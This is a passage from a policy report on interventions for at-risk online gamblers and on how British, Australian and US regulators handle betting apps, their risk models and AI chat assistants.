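The prompted customers lost as much as the others, even among the most active tenth. One likely reason is that the limits were easy to undo. The message refusing a deposit included a link for changing the limit, although an increase took seven days to apply. About a third of the prompted customers who set a limit later raised or removed it, and they lost more than those who kept theirs. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that raising a limit, or setting one without a prompt, may be a sign of a gambling problem. A company could therefore add both to its risk model.

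Regular bettors are harder to persuade to set limits than people filling in a registration form. In *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury (2021) tested messages with 26,560 customers of four Australian sports and racing sites who had bet on at least five of the past 30 days. Within five days, 0.71% of those who got a message had set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who did not, or about six extra limits for every 1,000 messages.

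The size of the limit matters too. In Britain about one in five accounts has a deposit limit, but more than a third of those limits are above £50,000, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. Menus that list large amounts encourage customers to set high limits. When the team hid them in a field test, customers chose limits almost half as high. GambleAware, a charity that then relied on donations from gambling companies, funded a trial with more than 1,700 customers and reported that high preset values had the same effect.

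American betting companies point to voluntary tools when critics ask how they protect customers, as FanDuel and DraftKings did in their replies to CBS News. The evidence does not show that these tools are enough. In a study of almost 50,000 gamblers described by Riley and colleagues, 1.31% set a limit, as did 0.8% at the Australian company mentioned earlier. Heavy gamblers who set limits do tend to cut down afterward, but they may have already decided to. When Ivanova and colleagues prompted gamblers to set limits, many more did, but losses did not fall.

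Offering a weaker tool can also lead people to pass up a stronger one. In an online experiment with 6,049 British gamblers, the Behavioural Insights Team found signs that offering a spending limit alongside a bank's complete gambling block led some people at moderate or higher risk to choose the limit instead.

### Offer blocks

An offer block requires no decision from the customer, who will notice only that the free bets have stopped. No study appears to have tested one on flagged customers. The closest evidence is the opt-out experiment by Rockloff and colleagues, which found fewer short-term harms but probably overstated the effect. A block at one company would do less, because the customer's other betting apps would keep sending messages.

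### Phone calls

The strongest evidence for any response comes from *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020), a Norwegian trial of phone calls. The researchers drew 3,009 people from the 0.5% of Norsk Tipping's customers who had lost the most in the previous year. They matched these customers in groups of three by sex, age and losses, then randomly assigned one person in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

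The callers were company staff trained in motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out people's own reasons for changing instead of arguing with them. They told customers that their losses were among the highest and asked if they had time to talk. They then asked customers to guess their losses for the year, offered the true figure, and helped anyone who wanted to set a limit or take a break. The average call lasted six minutes.

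*Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) measured expected losses, meaning stakes multiplied by the margin, which removes the effect of luck. Over 12 months, these fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group with no contact. These figures cover only the 596 groups of three in which both the call and the letter got through. Staff completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 people they were meant to phone. If the rest had behaved like those with no contact, expected losses would have fallen by about 21.5% among everyone assigned to a call, three times the fall without contact. More than 93% of participants were still customers a year later. Norsk Tipping had no say in the study's design or publication.

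Of the 3,009 customers, 735 gambled mainly on sports. Callers judged 38% of the sports bettors they reached to be ready to change, compared with 58% of the heavy casino players. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they cut down.

A Swedish study included more sports bettors but had a weaker design. Svenska Spel, a state-owned company, phoned customers who had lost more than about €9,000 in a year (or €900 in a month if they were under 25) or whose self-test showed high risk. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,420 people whom staff reached with 1,504 who did not answer any of three calls. Four in five bet on sports. Three of the four authors worked for Svenska Spel.

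| In the four weeks after the call | Reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Set or lowered a limit | 10% | 5% |
| Excluded themselves | 11% | 8% |
| Fall in average expected loss | 25% | 19% |
| Stopped gambling with the company | 18% | 15% |
| Stopped, among sports bettors | 13% | 12% |
| Stopped, among casino and bingo players | 19% | 14% |

The differences in stopping were not significant overall or among sports bettors. People who answer a call from a gambling company may also differ from those who don't. The 19% fall among customers nobody reached is a reason for caution, since companies tend to flag people when their spending is highest, and many would cut back anyway.

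That warning applies to a newer study of Norsk Tipping's calls, which had no control group. Landauer, summarizing it for the research site The BASIS, reports that 57% of 4,752 customers completed a call and nearly 44% lowered their loss limit during the call. Gambling fell over the next 12 weeks. It fell most among customers who had contacted the company themselves, new customers with high losses, and those the software had only recently classed as high risk. It fell least among people who had long been classed as high risk and people over 30 with high losses.

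The Dutch study *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) looks most favorable to cheap written contact. It matched 1,592 casino and sports betting customers, whom a company had emailed or phoned after software flagged them, with similar customers who had not been contacted. Over the next 30 days, 62% of those emailed and 66% of those phoned reduced their deposits by more than their matches did. Auer and Griffiths took 50% as the result expected by chance and concluded that both kinds of contact work, with no significant difference between them.

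The 50% baseline is probably too low. The researchers compared each customer with the average of several matches, and a few people who greatly increase their deposits can pull that average up. Suppose that, with no contact, seven customers in ten halve their deposits and the other three deposit two and a half times as much. The average rises by 10%, so seven in ten customers would count as improved. Counting the days on which people gambled reduces this distortion, and the result for emails on that measure was 49%. The analysis also left out the highest spenders because the researchers could not find matches for them. Auer, as mentioned earlier, works for Neccton.

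Norsk Rikstoto, Norway's horse betting company, is running a closer test of what a betting app would do. It is randomly assigning customers flagged by its algorithm to a motivational call or no call, according to *Proactive phone calls to Norsk Rikstoto customers to reduce risky gambling*. The trial has only 195 places and is due to finish at the end of December 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto*.

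### Limits and pauses the company imposes

An imposed limit blocks any deposit above it, but an early study shows that it does little if it is set too high. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records from 47,000 customers of the sports betting company bwin, which capped everyone's deposits and supported the research. Only 160 customers, or 0.3%, ever went over the cap, and their gambling was slightly worse afterward.

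A company can instead set a low default limit and let customers change it. According to *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, Norsk Rikstoto applies a monthly loss limit of 5,000 kroner to anyone who doesn't choose one, though customers can choose a limit above 50,000. The Behavioural Insights Team concluded from an online experiment that default deposit limits work, but people may behave differently in an experiment than when they are trying to win back money they need for rent. No randomized trial appears to have tested imposed limits on flagged customers.

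A forced pause locks the customer out for a set time, and its length seems to matter a great deal. Riley and colleagues describe a study of 7,190 players of Norwegian gambling machines, who had to stop for 90 seconds after an hour of play and gambled no less afterward. Another gambling operator imposed a 60-minute break on anyone who made ten deposits in 24 hours. Among 2,021 British customers, the share who stopped depositing that day rose from 27% to 68%, and the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45%. This was not a randomized trial, and it covers only the day of the break, but stopping a customer from chasing losses for one evening can save them a lot of money. Very short breaks may even backfire. In a laboratory study of 141 students, breaks of three and eight minutes both increased the craving to gamble, and the eight-minute break increased it more.

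### Self-exclusion and account closure

Customers who exclude themselves generally report that it helps. ACMA's *Self-excluded gamblers reporting a better quality of life* (2025) describes a survey in which 81% of respondents on BetStop, Australia's national self-exclusion register, had completely stopped betting on sports and races, and 77% reported a better quality of life. The survey had no comparison group, and people who relapsed may have been less willing to answer. ACMA's *BetStop* statistics show that 65,430 people had registered by June 2026, and 40,160 of them had an active exclusion.

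Short exclusions do less than longer ones. In a randomized trial that Riley and colleagues describe, a seven-day exclusion reduced cravings among at-risk online gamblers but did not change how much they gambled in the short term. Another study followed online poker players for a year after their exclusions ended. They spent less than similar players who had not excluded themselves, except for heavier gamblers who had chosen exclusions shorter than three months.

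Companies can also exclude customers who haven't asked to be excluded. German law requires them to bar anyone they have reason to believe is at risk of addiction or betting beyond their means, and the ban covers almost all licensed gambling. Companies seldom exclude customers this way. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (Meyer, 2025) reports that only 2.4% of the exclusions at sports betting companies in 2024 came from the company or a relative, and customers requested the rest. Meyer suspects a conflict of interest, which seems likely given how much revenue these customers bring in.

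The limited evidence on imposed bans is encouraging. A study of German casino customers, which Meyer cites, found similar rates of abstinence and similar reductions in gambling among people who had excluded themselves and people excluded by others. That weakens the argument that a ban works only if the customer wants it. The finding may not apply to betting apps, though, because casinos have staff who check identity at the door, and a banned customer can reach another app more easily than another casino.

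### Whether restrictions send customers elsewhere

The main objection to all of the stronger responses is that customers will move to another company or to an unlicensed site with no protections, and some do. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports that many people in Sweden gamble despite excluding themselves, typically on foreign sites. A study of Swedish patients, *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, found that those who do so are more likely to have other psychiatric illnesses. The people most likely to evade a ban may therefore be among those who need it most.

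The British figures suggest that the problem is real but limited. In a 2024 Ipsos evaluation, 8% of more than 4,600 GamStop users said they had used unlicensed sites, according to the scheme's own newsletter. Some of them may have done so before registering, and other users may not have admitted it. If the other 92% had stopped gambling entirely, the 8% would have had to lose more than twelve times as much as before for self-exclusion to increase the group's total losses. Some of the 92% will have kept gambling, but the margin is large.

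Evidence on limits points the same way. In a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, cited in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, very few reported gambling with other companies after reaching a compulsory loss limit. The survey would have missed anyone who had left Norsk Tipping because of the limit, and according to a review cited in the same paper, higher-risk gamblers might be the ones who leave. One company's account data can't show whether customers gamble elsewhere. Norsk Tipping's trial of phone calls has this gap too, although the company held almost 80% of Norway's regulated market.

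The objection is strongest when one company closes an account on its own, because the customer can still bet with other companies. A national exclusion register prevents this among licensed companies. The objection hardly applies to a block on promotional offers, which gives customers less reason to bet without taking away anything they had paid for.

### Tone, timing and who makes contact

The wording of a short message seems to matter little. In Heirene and Gainsbury's trial, messages about the personal benefits of a limit, or about other people's good experiences, worked no better than plain information. Emails also worked as well as notifications inside the account.

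Tone may matter more in conversation. Auer and Griffiths cite a review of 11 studies that found personalized feedback worked best for people with more severe problems and when combined with motivational interviewing. It was less effective when delivered in person without that technique, or when it included the person's score on a test of gambling severity. A chatbot that told customers their risk scores would repeat that mistake. Riley and colleagues cite a study in which people with gambling problems became very distressed when they saw how much they had lost, so anyone who gives them the figure should be ready to help them cope with that distress.

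Several findings favor early contact. Prompts to set a limit worked best during registration, and Norsk Tipping's calls were followed by the largest falls among new customers and people who had recently become high risk. During play, a losing streak seems to be a poor time for a generic message. In one study of gambling machines, players who saw warnings while winning made fewer spins, but those who saw them while losing did not slow down. If a customer is emptying a bank account, the app shouldn't wait for the streak to end, which is a reason to use a long pause instead of a message.

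It is less clear whether software can replace a human caller. The Norwegian trial found a call clearly better than a letter, but a chatbot, unlike a letter, can ask questions and respond to the answers. No published trial appears to have compared a chatbot with a trained caller for flagged customers. Greo Evidence Insights' *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble* describes the evidence on AI-driven nudges as limited and warns that, without careful human oversight, they could make harmful gambling worse.

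Cost is a weaker argument for automation than it seems. In the earlier example, software flagged 11,800 of an app's 100,000 customers. If staff reached 63% of them, as in Norway, and each call took six minutes, they would spend about 740 hours talking. If dialing and notes took as long again, five full-time employees could phone everyone flagged in about two months.

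## The rules in Britain and Australia

A betting company in Britain has a legal duty to look for signs that gambling is harming a customer and to act on them. Australian law relies more on tools that customers must choose to use and on bans on particular offers and messages. Both countries wrote most of their rules before betting apps had chat assistants, so they are much clearer about free bets than about betting tips.

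### The British duty to identify, act and evaluate

Any company that takes online bets from people in Great Britain needs a license from the Gambling Commission. Breaking a license condition can lead to a fine, the loss of the license or prosecution. The most important condition for customers at risk is in the Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, most of which took effect in September 2022. Companies must monitor customers from the day they open an account, identify possible harm, act on it, and evaluate whether the action worked.

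Companies must use at least seven kinds of evidence: the amount a customer spends, the pattern of spending, time spent gambling, behavior such as chasing losses, what the customer tells the company, the use of tools such as limits, and account signs such as failed deposits. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), which companies must take into account, gives examples of each. Its examples of what customers tell the company include hints about problems, anger, frequent complaints about not winning, and requests for bonuses after losses.

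A message to an embedded assistant fits that description as well as one to a support agent. In one scenario in the guidance, a customer uses a chat function to discuss how a recent bereavement has affected their gambling. The company should then review the account, make sure suitable limits are in place, and close the account if its concerns are serious. If a customer talks about self-harm, the company needs a process for escalating the risk, to the emergency services if necessary. The guidance also describes an enforcement case in which a company kept offering bonuses to a customer who had mentioned both a bereavement and a struggle with gambling.

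Hiring an outside firm does not remove the duty. The Commission seems to have written this rule with game suppliers in mind, but the wording covers any aspect of the business related to the licensed activities, which probably includes an assistant run by another firm.

The guidance arranges the possible responses by strength:

| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Early | Pop-ups or emails about limits, information on spending, temporary caps while staff make checks |
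| Medium | Phone calls, referral to sources of help, less direct marketing |
| Medium-strong | Making the customer set a spending limit, showing the customer fewer products |
| Strong | No direct marketing or new bonuses, a limit or time-out set by the company |
| Very strong | Closing the account |

A company can start at any level and must move up if its first response fails. It has to check whether a response worked by comparing the customer's gambling before and after. The guidance also recommends giving a sample of customers a problem gambling questionnaire from time to time, which would provide the PGSI scores that most risk models lack.

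Each year, a company must also interact with a minimum share of its customers, equal to the average of the official problem gambling rates for its products, weighted by the revenue from each. For example, if the rates were 2% for sports betting and 8% for online casino games, a company that earned 40% of its revenue from betting and 60% from casino games would have to interact with at least 5.6% of its customers (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 8%), or 5,600 out of 100,000. This stops a company from claiming that it has hardly any at-risk customers. But a tailored pop-up about deposit limits counts as an interaction, and the trials of pop-ups gave little reason to think that they change anyone's gambling.

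### What must happen when the signs are strong

When a customer shows strong indicators of harm, the company must stop marketing to them and prevent them from taking up new bonuses. It must also have automated processes that act promptly on these indicators. The guidance suggests an immediate block on gambling or deposits, or a deposit limit, which can stay in place until a member of staff has considered the case. Customers are entitled to the same protection overnight and at weekends as during the day, so in practice software has to provide it.

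Each company decides what counts as a strong indicator, and could choose a cutoff so strict that it misses most customers with a gambling problem. During the consultation on these rules, some respondents wanted the Gambling Commission to specify an action for every indicator, but it set minimum standards and left the details to companies. Its guidance warns against setting deposit or loss thresholds too high. The Commission can also challenge a company's definition afterward, but by then the customers whom the definition missed may have received months of free bets.

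According to the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023), free bets, bet credits, matched deposits and anything else aimed at an individual customer are likely to count as bonuses, but promotions open to everyone generally do not. The block on bonuses should cover all of a company's products and, where relevant, the other brands in its group. It does not apply to rival companies.

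Two exceptions weaken the rule. The first is for bonuses that a customer has already started to earn. If an offer requires £50 of spending and the customer has spent £25 when the software flags the account, the offer does not count as new. The company must then decide whether to let the customer finish, and commercial considerations should play no part. If it does, a customer with strong signs of harm can spend another £25 to get a reward for gambling.

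The second exception is for rewards other than money, such as match tickets or dinners. The outright ban does not apply to these, but companies should continue them only if they don't increase the risk of harm. The steak dinners that DraftKings gave Joe Early would have fallen under this less strict rule.

The Commission's documents are inconsistent about how much human checking automated decisions need. The code requires a company to manually review how the process worked in each customer's case. Under the guidance, the company must tell customers about the decision and their right to contest it, but needs to do a full manual review only if they contest it. The difference could amount to thousands of reviews a year at a large company. For blocks on offers, the looser requirement seems sensible because a mistaken block does the customer little harm. Mistakenly blocking withdrawals or closing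 an account would do more harm, so those decisions deserve manual review.

The Gambling Commission continues to fine companies for failures in this area. According to its *News* page for August 2026, the online company QuinnBet is to pay £609,104 for failures in social responsibility and in preventing money laundering. In October, L & L Europe was to pay £900,000 for failures that included unnecessary delays to withdrawals. Such delays can harm customers at risk, because money still in the account is easy to gamble again.

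### Marketing consent, bonuses and VIP customers

Other rules protect customers whether or not they show signs of harm. Since May 2025, companies have needed separate marketing consent for each type of product and each channel. A customer can agree to emails about betting, for example, but refuse texts and anything about casino games. This makes it harder for companies to move football bettors on to slots.

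Two more rules took effect on 19 January 2026, according to the law firm Wiggin's timeline of British gambling reform. Companies can no longer offer promotions that require customers to use more than one type of gambling, such as free slot spins for betting on football. They also cannot require customers to stake more than ten times the value of a bonus before withdrawing their winnings. A customer with a £10 bonus now has to stake at most £100, and loses £4.50 of that on average at a 4.5% margin. If the requirement were fifty times the bonus, the customer would have to stake £500 and would lose £22.50 on average, more than twice the bonus. The same revision deleted an older rule against rewards that depend on gambling for a set time or with a set frequency.

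VIP programs remain legal in Britain. Since October 2020, companies have had to take account of the Commission's guidance on high-value customers. Before inviting someone, a company should check that the customer can afford their gambling, look for signs of harm, and verify their identity and the source of their money. It should keep checking afterward, and a senior manager must be accountable for the program. A British company would find it hard to defend the VIP welcome email that DraftKings sent Jake Pearson the day after he chased heavy losses.

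In September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising in Great Britain (Dawson, 2026, *House of Lords committee calls for comprehensive ban on gambling ads*). The recommendation has no legal force, and Parliament would have to decide whether a ban should cover private messages and in-app offers to existing customers, the kinds of advertising that uplift and churn models control.

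### Financial checks in late 2026

Britain has one kind of financial check in force and another on the way. The first is a light check of public records for signs of serious financial trouble, such as bankruptcy. Since 28 February 2025, the Gambling Commission has required companies to run it when a customer's deposits minus withdrawals exceed £150 in any 30 days, unless they have checked that customer in the past year. The threshold had been £500 for the previous six months. Someone who loses £300 over a weekend would trigger the check, but their public record may be clean even if the £300 was rent money.

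The second kind, the financial risk assessment, uses credit records. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) announced the decision in July, with these thresholds for deposits minus withdrawals:

| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | Customers under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest companies only | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
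| Final stage | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

In *Financial risk assessments update* (2026), Helen Rhodes, the Commission's director of major policy projects, explains how an assessment works. A credit reference agency gives the betting company an overall result and reports whether the customer is on a debt management plan, has defaulted on a debt, or has fallen behind on payments several times or by a large amount. The customer supplies no documents, and the check does not affect their credit score. If it shows financial difficulties, the company considers what else it knows about the customer and chooses a response, such as less marketing or help with setting a limit.

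In the pilot, the highest-spending customers were two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. The agencies could assess 97% of customers above the thresholds without asking them for anything. Fewer than 3% of accounts would need an assessment, so fewer than one in 1,000 would face a request for documents or bank data.

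Companies may not use the assessment results for commercial purposes. Without this rule, the results would help an uplift model separate high spenders with plenty of money from those about to run out.

No company has to carry out these assessments yet. On 17 November 2026 the Commission named the groups working on them and said it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*). During the early stages, the Commission will not penalize a company that fails to act on an assessment but meets its existing duties. A company could therefore learn that a customer has defaulted on several debts and ignore it, although the customer-interaction code would still require the company to act on other signs of harm.

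Even the final thresholds apply to each company separately. The customer in the earlier example who loses £150 a week with each of four companies would lose about £1,930 with each one in 90 days, or £7,700 in total, without reaching £3,000 with any of them. Rhodes defends the high thresholds by saying that credit information is sensitive. That is a good reason to limit who sees it, but the high thresholds mean the assessments will mostly miss people whose losses are large only in relation to their income.

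### What the Commission has said about AI

The customer-interaction code doesn't mention AI, but it applies to a company's "systems and processes", whatever software they run on. The Commission has given its views on AI mainly in speeches and warnings.

In *IAGR 2025 Conference keynote* (2025), Andrew Rhodes, then the Commission's chief executive, recalled that five or six years earlier, companies often had no policy for talking to customers about harm. Later they had policies but did not always follow them, and then they followed them badly or inconsistently. He said that in the past year, more companies had begun using generative AI to make these conversations more consistent and to measure their consistency. Rhodes reasoned that machines are less variable than people. This is truer of a fixed rule than of a chatbot, because a language model's response may depend on what else the customer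 has been discussing, as CNET's test of ChatGPT and Gemini suggested.

Rhodes also worried about "hyper personalisation", in which companies show people content that suits them better and better. He wanted to avoid a point where customers feel "an increased intensity that nobody necessarily intended". The earlier recommender example fits this description, since the parlay rose to the top of the screen after a loss without anyone programming it to. Rhodes did not propose a rule about hyper personalisation in the speech.

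According to the same speech, the Commission found that companies had restricted 4.31% of active accounts over a year for commercial reasons, and that those customers were far more likely than others to be in profit. Companies usually cut the maximum stake, often to 0.1% of the normal limit. In a "reasonable percentage" of cases, they had restricted or suspended the account after as few as five bets. Recognizing a problem gambler is a different task from recognizing a skilled bettor, and probably a harder one, but companies that can restrict accounts this quickly have the technical means to limit the stakes of customers who are losing.

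The Commission has been blunter about money laundering. It warned that companies' AI tools are often poorly configured and that the companies don't understand them, according to Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission warns AI tools may be undermining operator compliance*. John Pierce, the Commission's director of enforcement, cautioned companies against relying blindly on the technology, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK businesses rely too much on AI for money laundering monitoring*. Software that flags gambling harm uses much of the same account data and often comes from outside vendors, so it likely has the same faults.

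The Commission's licenses do not cover general chatbots. After tests showed chatbots naming casinos not covered by Britain's self-exclusion scheme, a member of parliament asked what the government was doing about AI advice on getting around gambling rules. The minister Ian Murray replied in a written answer, *Gambling* (2026), that chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act must protect users from illegal content, and that the government would go further if the evidence justified it.

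### The Sky Betting case

A problem gambler known as RTM also challenged targeted marketing under British data protection law, in a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. He used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account. The company placed cookies on his devices, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing. RTM argued that this was unlawful and had led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. The data protection regulator reprimanded the company in September 2024 for placing cookies unlawfully, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May.

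The main question was whether RTM had consented, and in January 2025 the High Court held that he had not. Mrs Justice Collins Rice divided consent into three strands. The first was what the person actually had in mind, the second, failing that, was whether they had made a fully autonomous choice, and the third was a minimum standard of evidence. RTM had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but his consent fell short on all three because his gambling had impaired his ability to choose. The judge concluded that all the company's activities over the period were unlawful.

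The ruling alarmed companies far beyond gambling, because a click on a banner doesn't show a customer's state of mind. The Court of Appeal overturned it on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, holding that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person signified agreement through a statement or another clear action, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and whether the person was vulnerable is irrelevant.

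The appeal judges went further than Sky Betting had asked, ruling that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem does not count when a court considers consent. Sky Betting and the data protection regulator had both argued that it should. Under this approach, consent from someone with a risk flag is as good as anyone else's, even if the company's own software set the flag. The judges also found that the company's profiling of RTM for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, and that the rules on online gambling do not affect what consent means.

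An objective test makes sense for cookie banners, which millions of people click. Excluding what the company knows is harder to defend, because a company that has put a risk flag on an account already has evidence that the customer may have a problem. The decision leaves the protection of flagged customers to the Commission's license conditions, which did not yet ban marketing to customers with strong indicators of harm when RTM was gambling. Even if a company breaches those conditions, a customer who is harmed may struggle to recover any money. Graham Calvert sued William Hill for letting him bet after he had asked it to stop him, but the Court of Appeal rejected his claim in 2008 on the grounds that he would have lost his money elsewhere.

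The appeal judges sent RTM's case back to the High Court, as SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reports, and invited arguments about which issues remain. A third law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), thinks that some of the judges' side remarks may allow a different argument. It could rest on the separate requirement in data protection law that companies use personal data fairly, even when they have consent.

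### A flagged customer in Britain

Suppose a British customer has lost £300 over a weekend and the company's software has flagged the account for signs of problem gambling. The company is due to send the customer a free bet on Thursday. That evening, the customer opens the app and asks the assistant for a tip.

If the flag meets the company's definition of a strong indicator, the company cannot legally offer the free bet. This applies to email, text and the app's first screen, even if the customer has consented to marketing. If the flag is weaker, the company must still respond, but it could show a pop-up about deposit limits and send the free bet anyway.

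No rule clearly prohibits the assistant's betting tip. If the assistant started the conversation by suggesting a bet on that night's match, this would probably count as targeted marketing, which is prohibited for customers with a strong flag. A tip given in answer to a customer's question is harder to classify, and the guidance does not address it. It is also unclear how the rules apply to the ranking of bets on the first screen. The guidance mentions showing customers fewer products, but as one option among several.

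The company still has its general duty to minimize harm, and the customer's question is itself evidence. If the customer adds that they need to win the £300 back, they have told the company that they are chasing losses. A company that had stopped this customer's free bets and then had its assistant recommend a parlay would have trouble justifying the recommendation to the Commission. But it would have to do so months later, if at all, while the customer would get the tip and could place the bet that night. The law requires some automated response to strong indicators but lets the company choose whether to block betting.

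### Australia's consumer protection framework

Australian states and territories license betting companies, and most online companies hold a license from the Northern Territory. Federal law bans online casinos and online betting on sports matches in progress, although customers can still bet on those matches by phone. An Australian app therefore cannot move a losing football bettor on to slots, as a British one can.

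The National Consumer Protection Framework, which Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed in 2018, introduced ten measures in stages. Companies cannot lend customers money to bet or have dealings with payday lenders. They must verify customers' identities, make it easy to close an account, train their staff, display standard warnings such as "Chances are you're about to lose", and send monthly statements of wins and losses. They must also let customers set a deposit limit and prompt them to consider one. The other two measures restrict inducements and set up a national self-exclusion register, BetStop. Since June 2024, federal law has also banned the use of credit cards for online betting.

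Most of these measures give customers information or tools, and the evidence for such tools is mixed. Monthly statements at least show customers how much they have lost, which few of them know.

Australia's duty to look for harm is weaker than Britain's. The Northern Territory's 2019 code of practice tells companies to watch for "red flag" behavior and respond in a way that suits the circumstances. ACMA, Australia's communications regulator, lists Britain, Sweden and Denmark, but not Australia, as examples of countries that require companies to detect and act on harmful gambling.

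### Offers, messages and BetStop

The inducement rules bar a company from offering a free bet or other reward for opening an account or referring a friend. Existing customers can still receive free bets, but the company must let them withdraw any winnings without first staking the money again. It can send direct marketing only to customers who have expressly agreed to it, and it must let them opt out.

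A reward for joining is hard to distinguish from an attractive price. ACMA's paper reproduces a Facebook advertisement from September 2025 that combined a potential customer's favorite team with discounted odds to encourage them to sign up. ACMA presents the advertisement as an example of personalization and does not discuss whether it broke the rules.

Australia's BetStop register lets people exclude themselves from every licensed online and telephone betting company at once, for any period from three months to life. Companies must close the accounts of people on the register, refuse to open new ones for them and send them no marketing. People who have not excluded themselves can still stop marketing emails and texts, because federal spam law requires consent and a working way to unsubscribe.

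The communications regulator enforces both sets of rules and has fined some of the largest companies. In 2022 Sportsbet paid A$2.5 million and agreed to refund customers about A$1.2 million, after sending more than 150,000 messages to some 37,000 people who had tried to unsubscribe. In 2025 Tabcorp, the second-largest online betting company, paid about A$4 million for sending VIP customers more than 5,700 texts and WhatsApp messages, some with no way to unsubscribe. PointsBet paid about A$500,000 the same year for breaking the spam and self-exclusion rules.

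The Sportsbet penalty came to about A$17 a message and the Tabcorp one to about A$700. A company might treat fines at the lower rate as a marketing cost, since one customer who returns and chases losses can be worth far more than A$17. Fines at the higher rate are much harder to ignore. The Tabcorp case also shows that the rules cover a VIP host's personal messages as well as mass mailings.

### The communications regulator on AI

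ACMA's paper of April 2026 describes companies that use AI both to promote betting and to look for harm. Tabcorp uses AI to fill its app each day with offers based on each customer's behavior and interests and the season. It has also hired Mindway AI, whose software looks for problem gambling. ACMA describes no link between the two systems, so it is unclear whether Tabcorp stops showing these offers to customers whom Mindway's software flags.

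Mindway advertises that its software detects at least 87% of the cases that human experts would identify. This figure measures agreement with the experts, and a betting company can't use it to calculate how many of the flags will be wrong.

Several of the chatbots in the paper could affect customers at risk. Sportsbet's racing assistant carries a disclaimer that customers should not rely on any information it produces. The company's customer service chatbot resolves more than a third of chat enquiries without a person, so no staff member is there to notice signs of distress in those conversations. In 2025 Sportsbet also launched a chatbot that imitated an Australian football commentator and was reportedly trained to promote the company "subtly". Ladbrokes offers a tool called Form Genius that answers questions about runners and jockeys.

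ACMA is mainly concerned that companies may put engagement and revenue ahead of reducing harm when they use AI. It cites a warning from the competition regulator, the ACCC, about "hyper-nudging", in which a system keeps adjusting its prompts to steer an individual's choices. ACMA also recognizes that software can watch for growing stakes or long sessions around the clock and respond immediately. The paper's strongest finding is that the industry uses these systems widely, but it does not estimate how much harm they cause or prevent.

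The gaps identified in ACMA's paper are mostly about disclosure. ACMA attributes the industry's secrecy about AI partly to public scrutiny and proposed restrictions, and warns that some commentary about the technology is speculative. The paper creates no new duties, because ACMA wrote it to inform its work under the gambling law and does not set Australia's wider AI policy. Regulators elsewhere have looked for ways to avoid depending on company disclosure. Spain's regulator is building its own AI system to monitor more than 60 indicators across licensed companies.

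The proposed restrictions come from an Australian parliamentary inquiry chaired by Peta Murphy, which reported in June 2023. It recommended banning all inducements to gamble online immediately and phasing out online gambling advertising over three years. At the end of 2025, the government had enacted neither. A ban on inducements would protect at-risk customers better than the present rules, because it would end free bets to existing customers without anyone having to identify who has a gambling problem.

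### A flagged customer in Australia

If the customer who lost the money at the weekend lives in Melbourne and has registered with BetStop, the law requires the company to have already closed their account. They would therefore receive no free bet and have no access to the assistant.

If a customer has only unsubscribed from marketing messages, the company cannot email or text them a free bet. Spam law probably doesn't cover an offer displayed inside the app, like the ones Tabcorp's software generates each day, because it is not an email or a text. The customer will see that offer when they open the app.

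Australia's national framework does not require a betting company to withhold offers from customers its software has flagged. If a flagged customer has agreed to marketing and not withdrawn consent, the company can still send a free bet. The Northern Territory's code might lead a careful company to withhold the offer or phone the customer instead, but the company decides how to respond.

The framework also does not stop the assistant from giving a tip, though the ban on online in-play betting limits how the customer can use it. They can place a parlay on Saturday's matches in the app, but once a match has started they must phone the company to bet on it, which makes it slower to chase a loss during the match. The company's standard warning may appear beside the bet, and any loss will appear in the customer's next monthly statement.

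## The rules in the United States

The United States has no national regulator for sports betting. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most states from legalizing it, and each state has since decided whether to allow betting apps and on what terms. A company such as DraftKings needs a license in every state where it takes bets, so the rules for the same app can be stricter in one state than in another. Americans bet nearly $167 billion on sports in 2025 and lost nearly $17 billion, according to a Taiwanese news summary by 方 (2026), *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*.

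Few states have rules about the software itself. According to Tupikova's *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (2026), Maine has none, and its draft code for online casinos would not add one. After the New York Times report on DraftKings, Maine's regulator said only that it was monitoring the use of AI "locally and nationally". Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have gone further.

### Massachusetts: limits on the use of customer data

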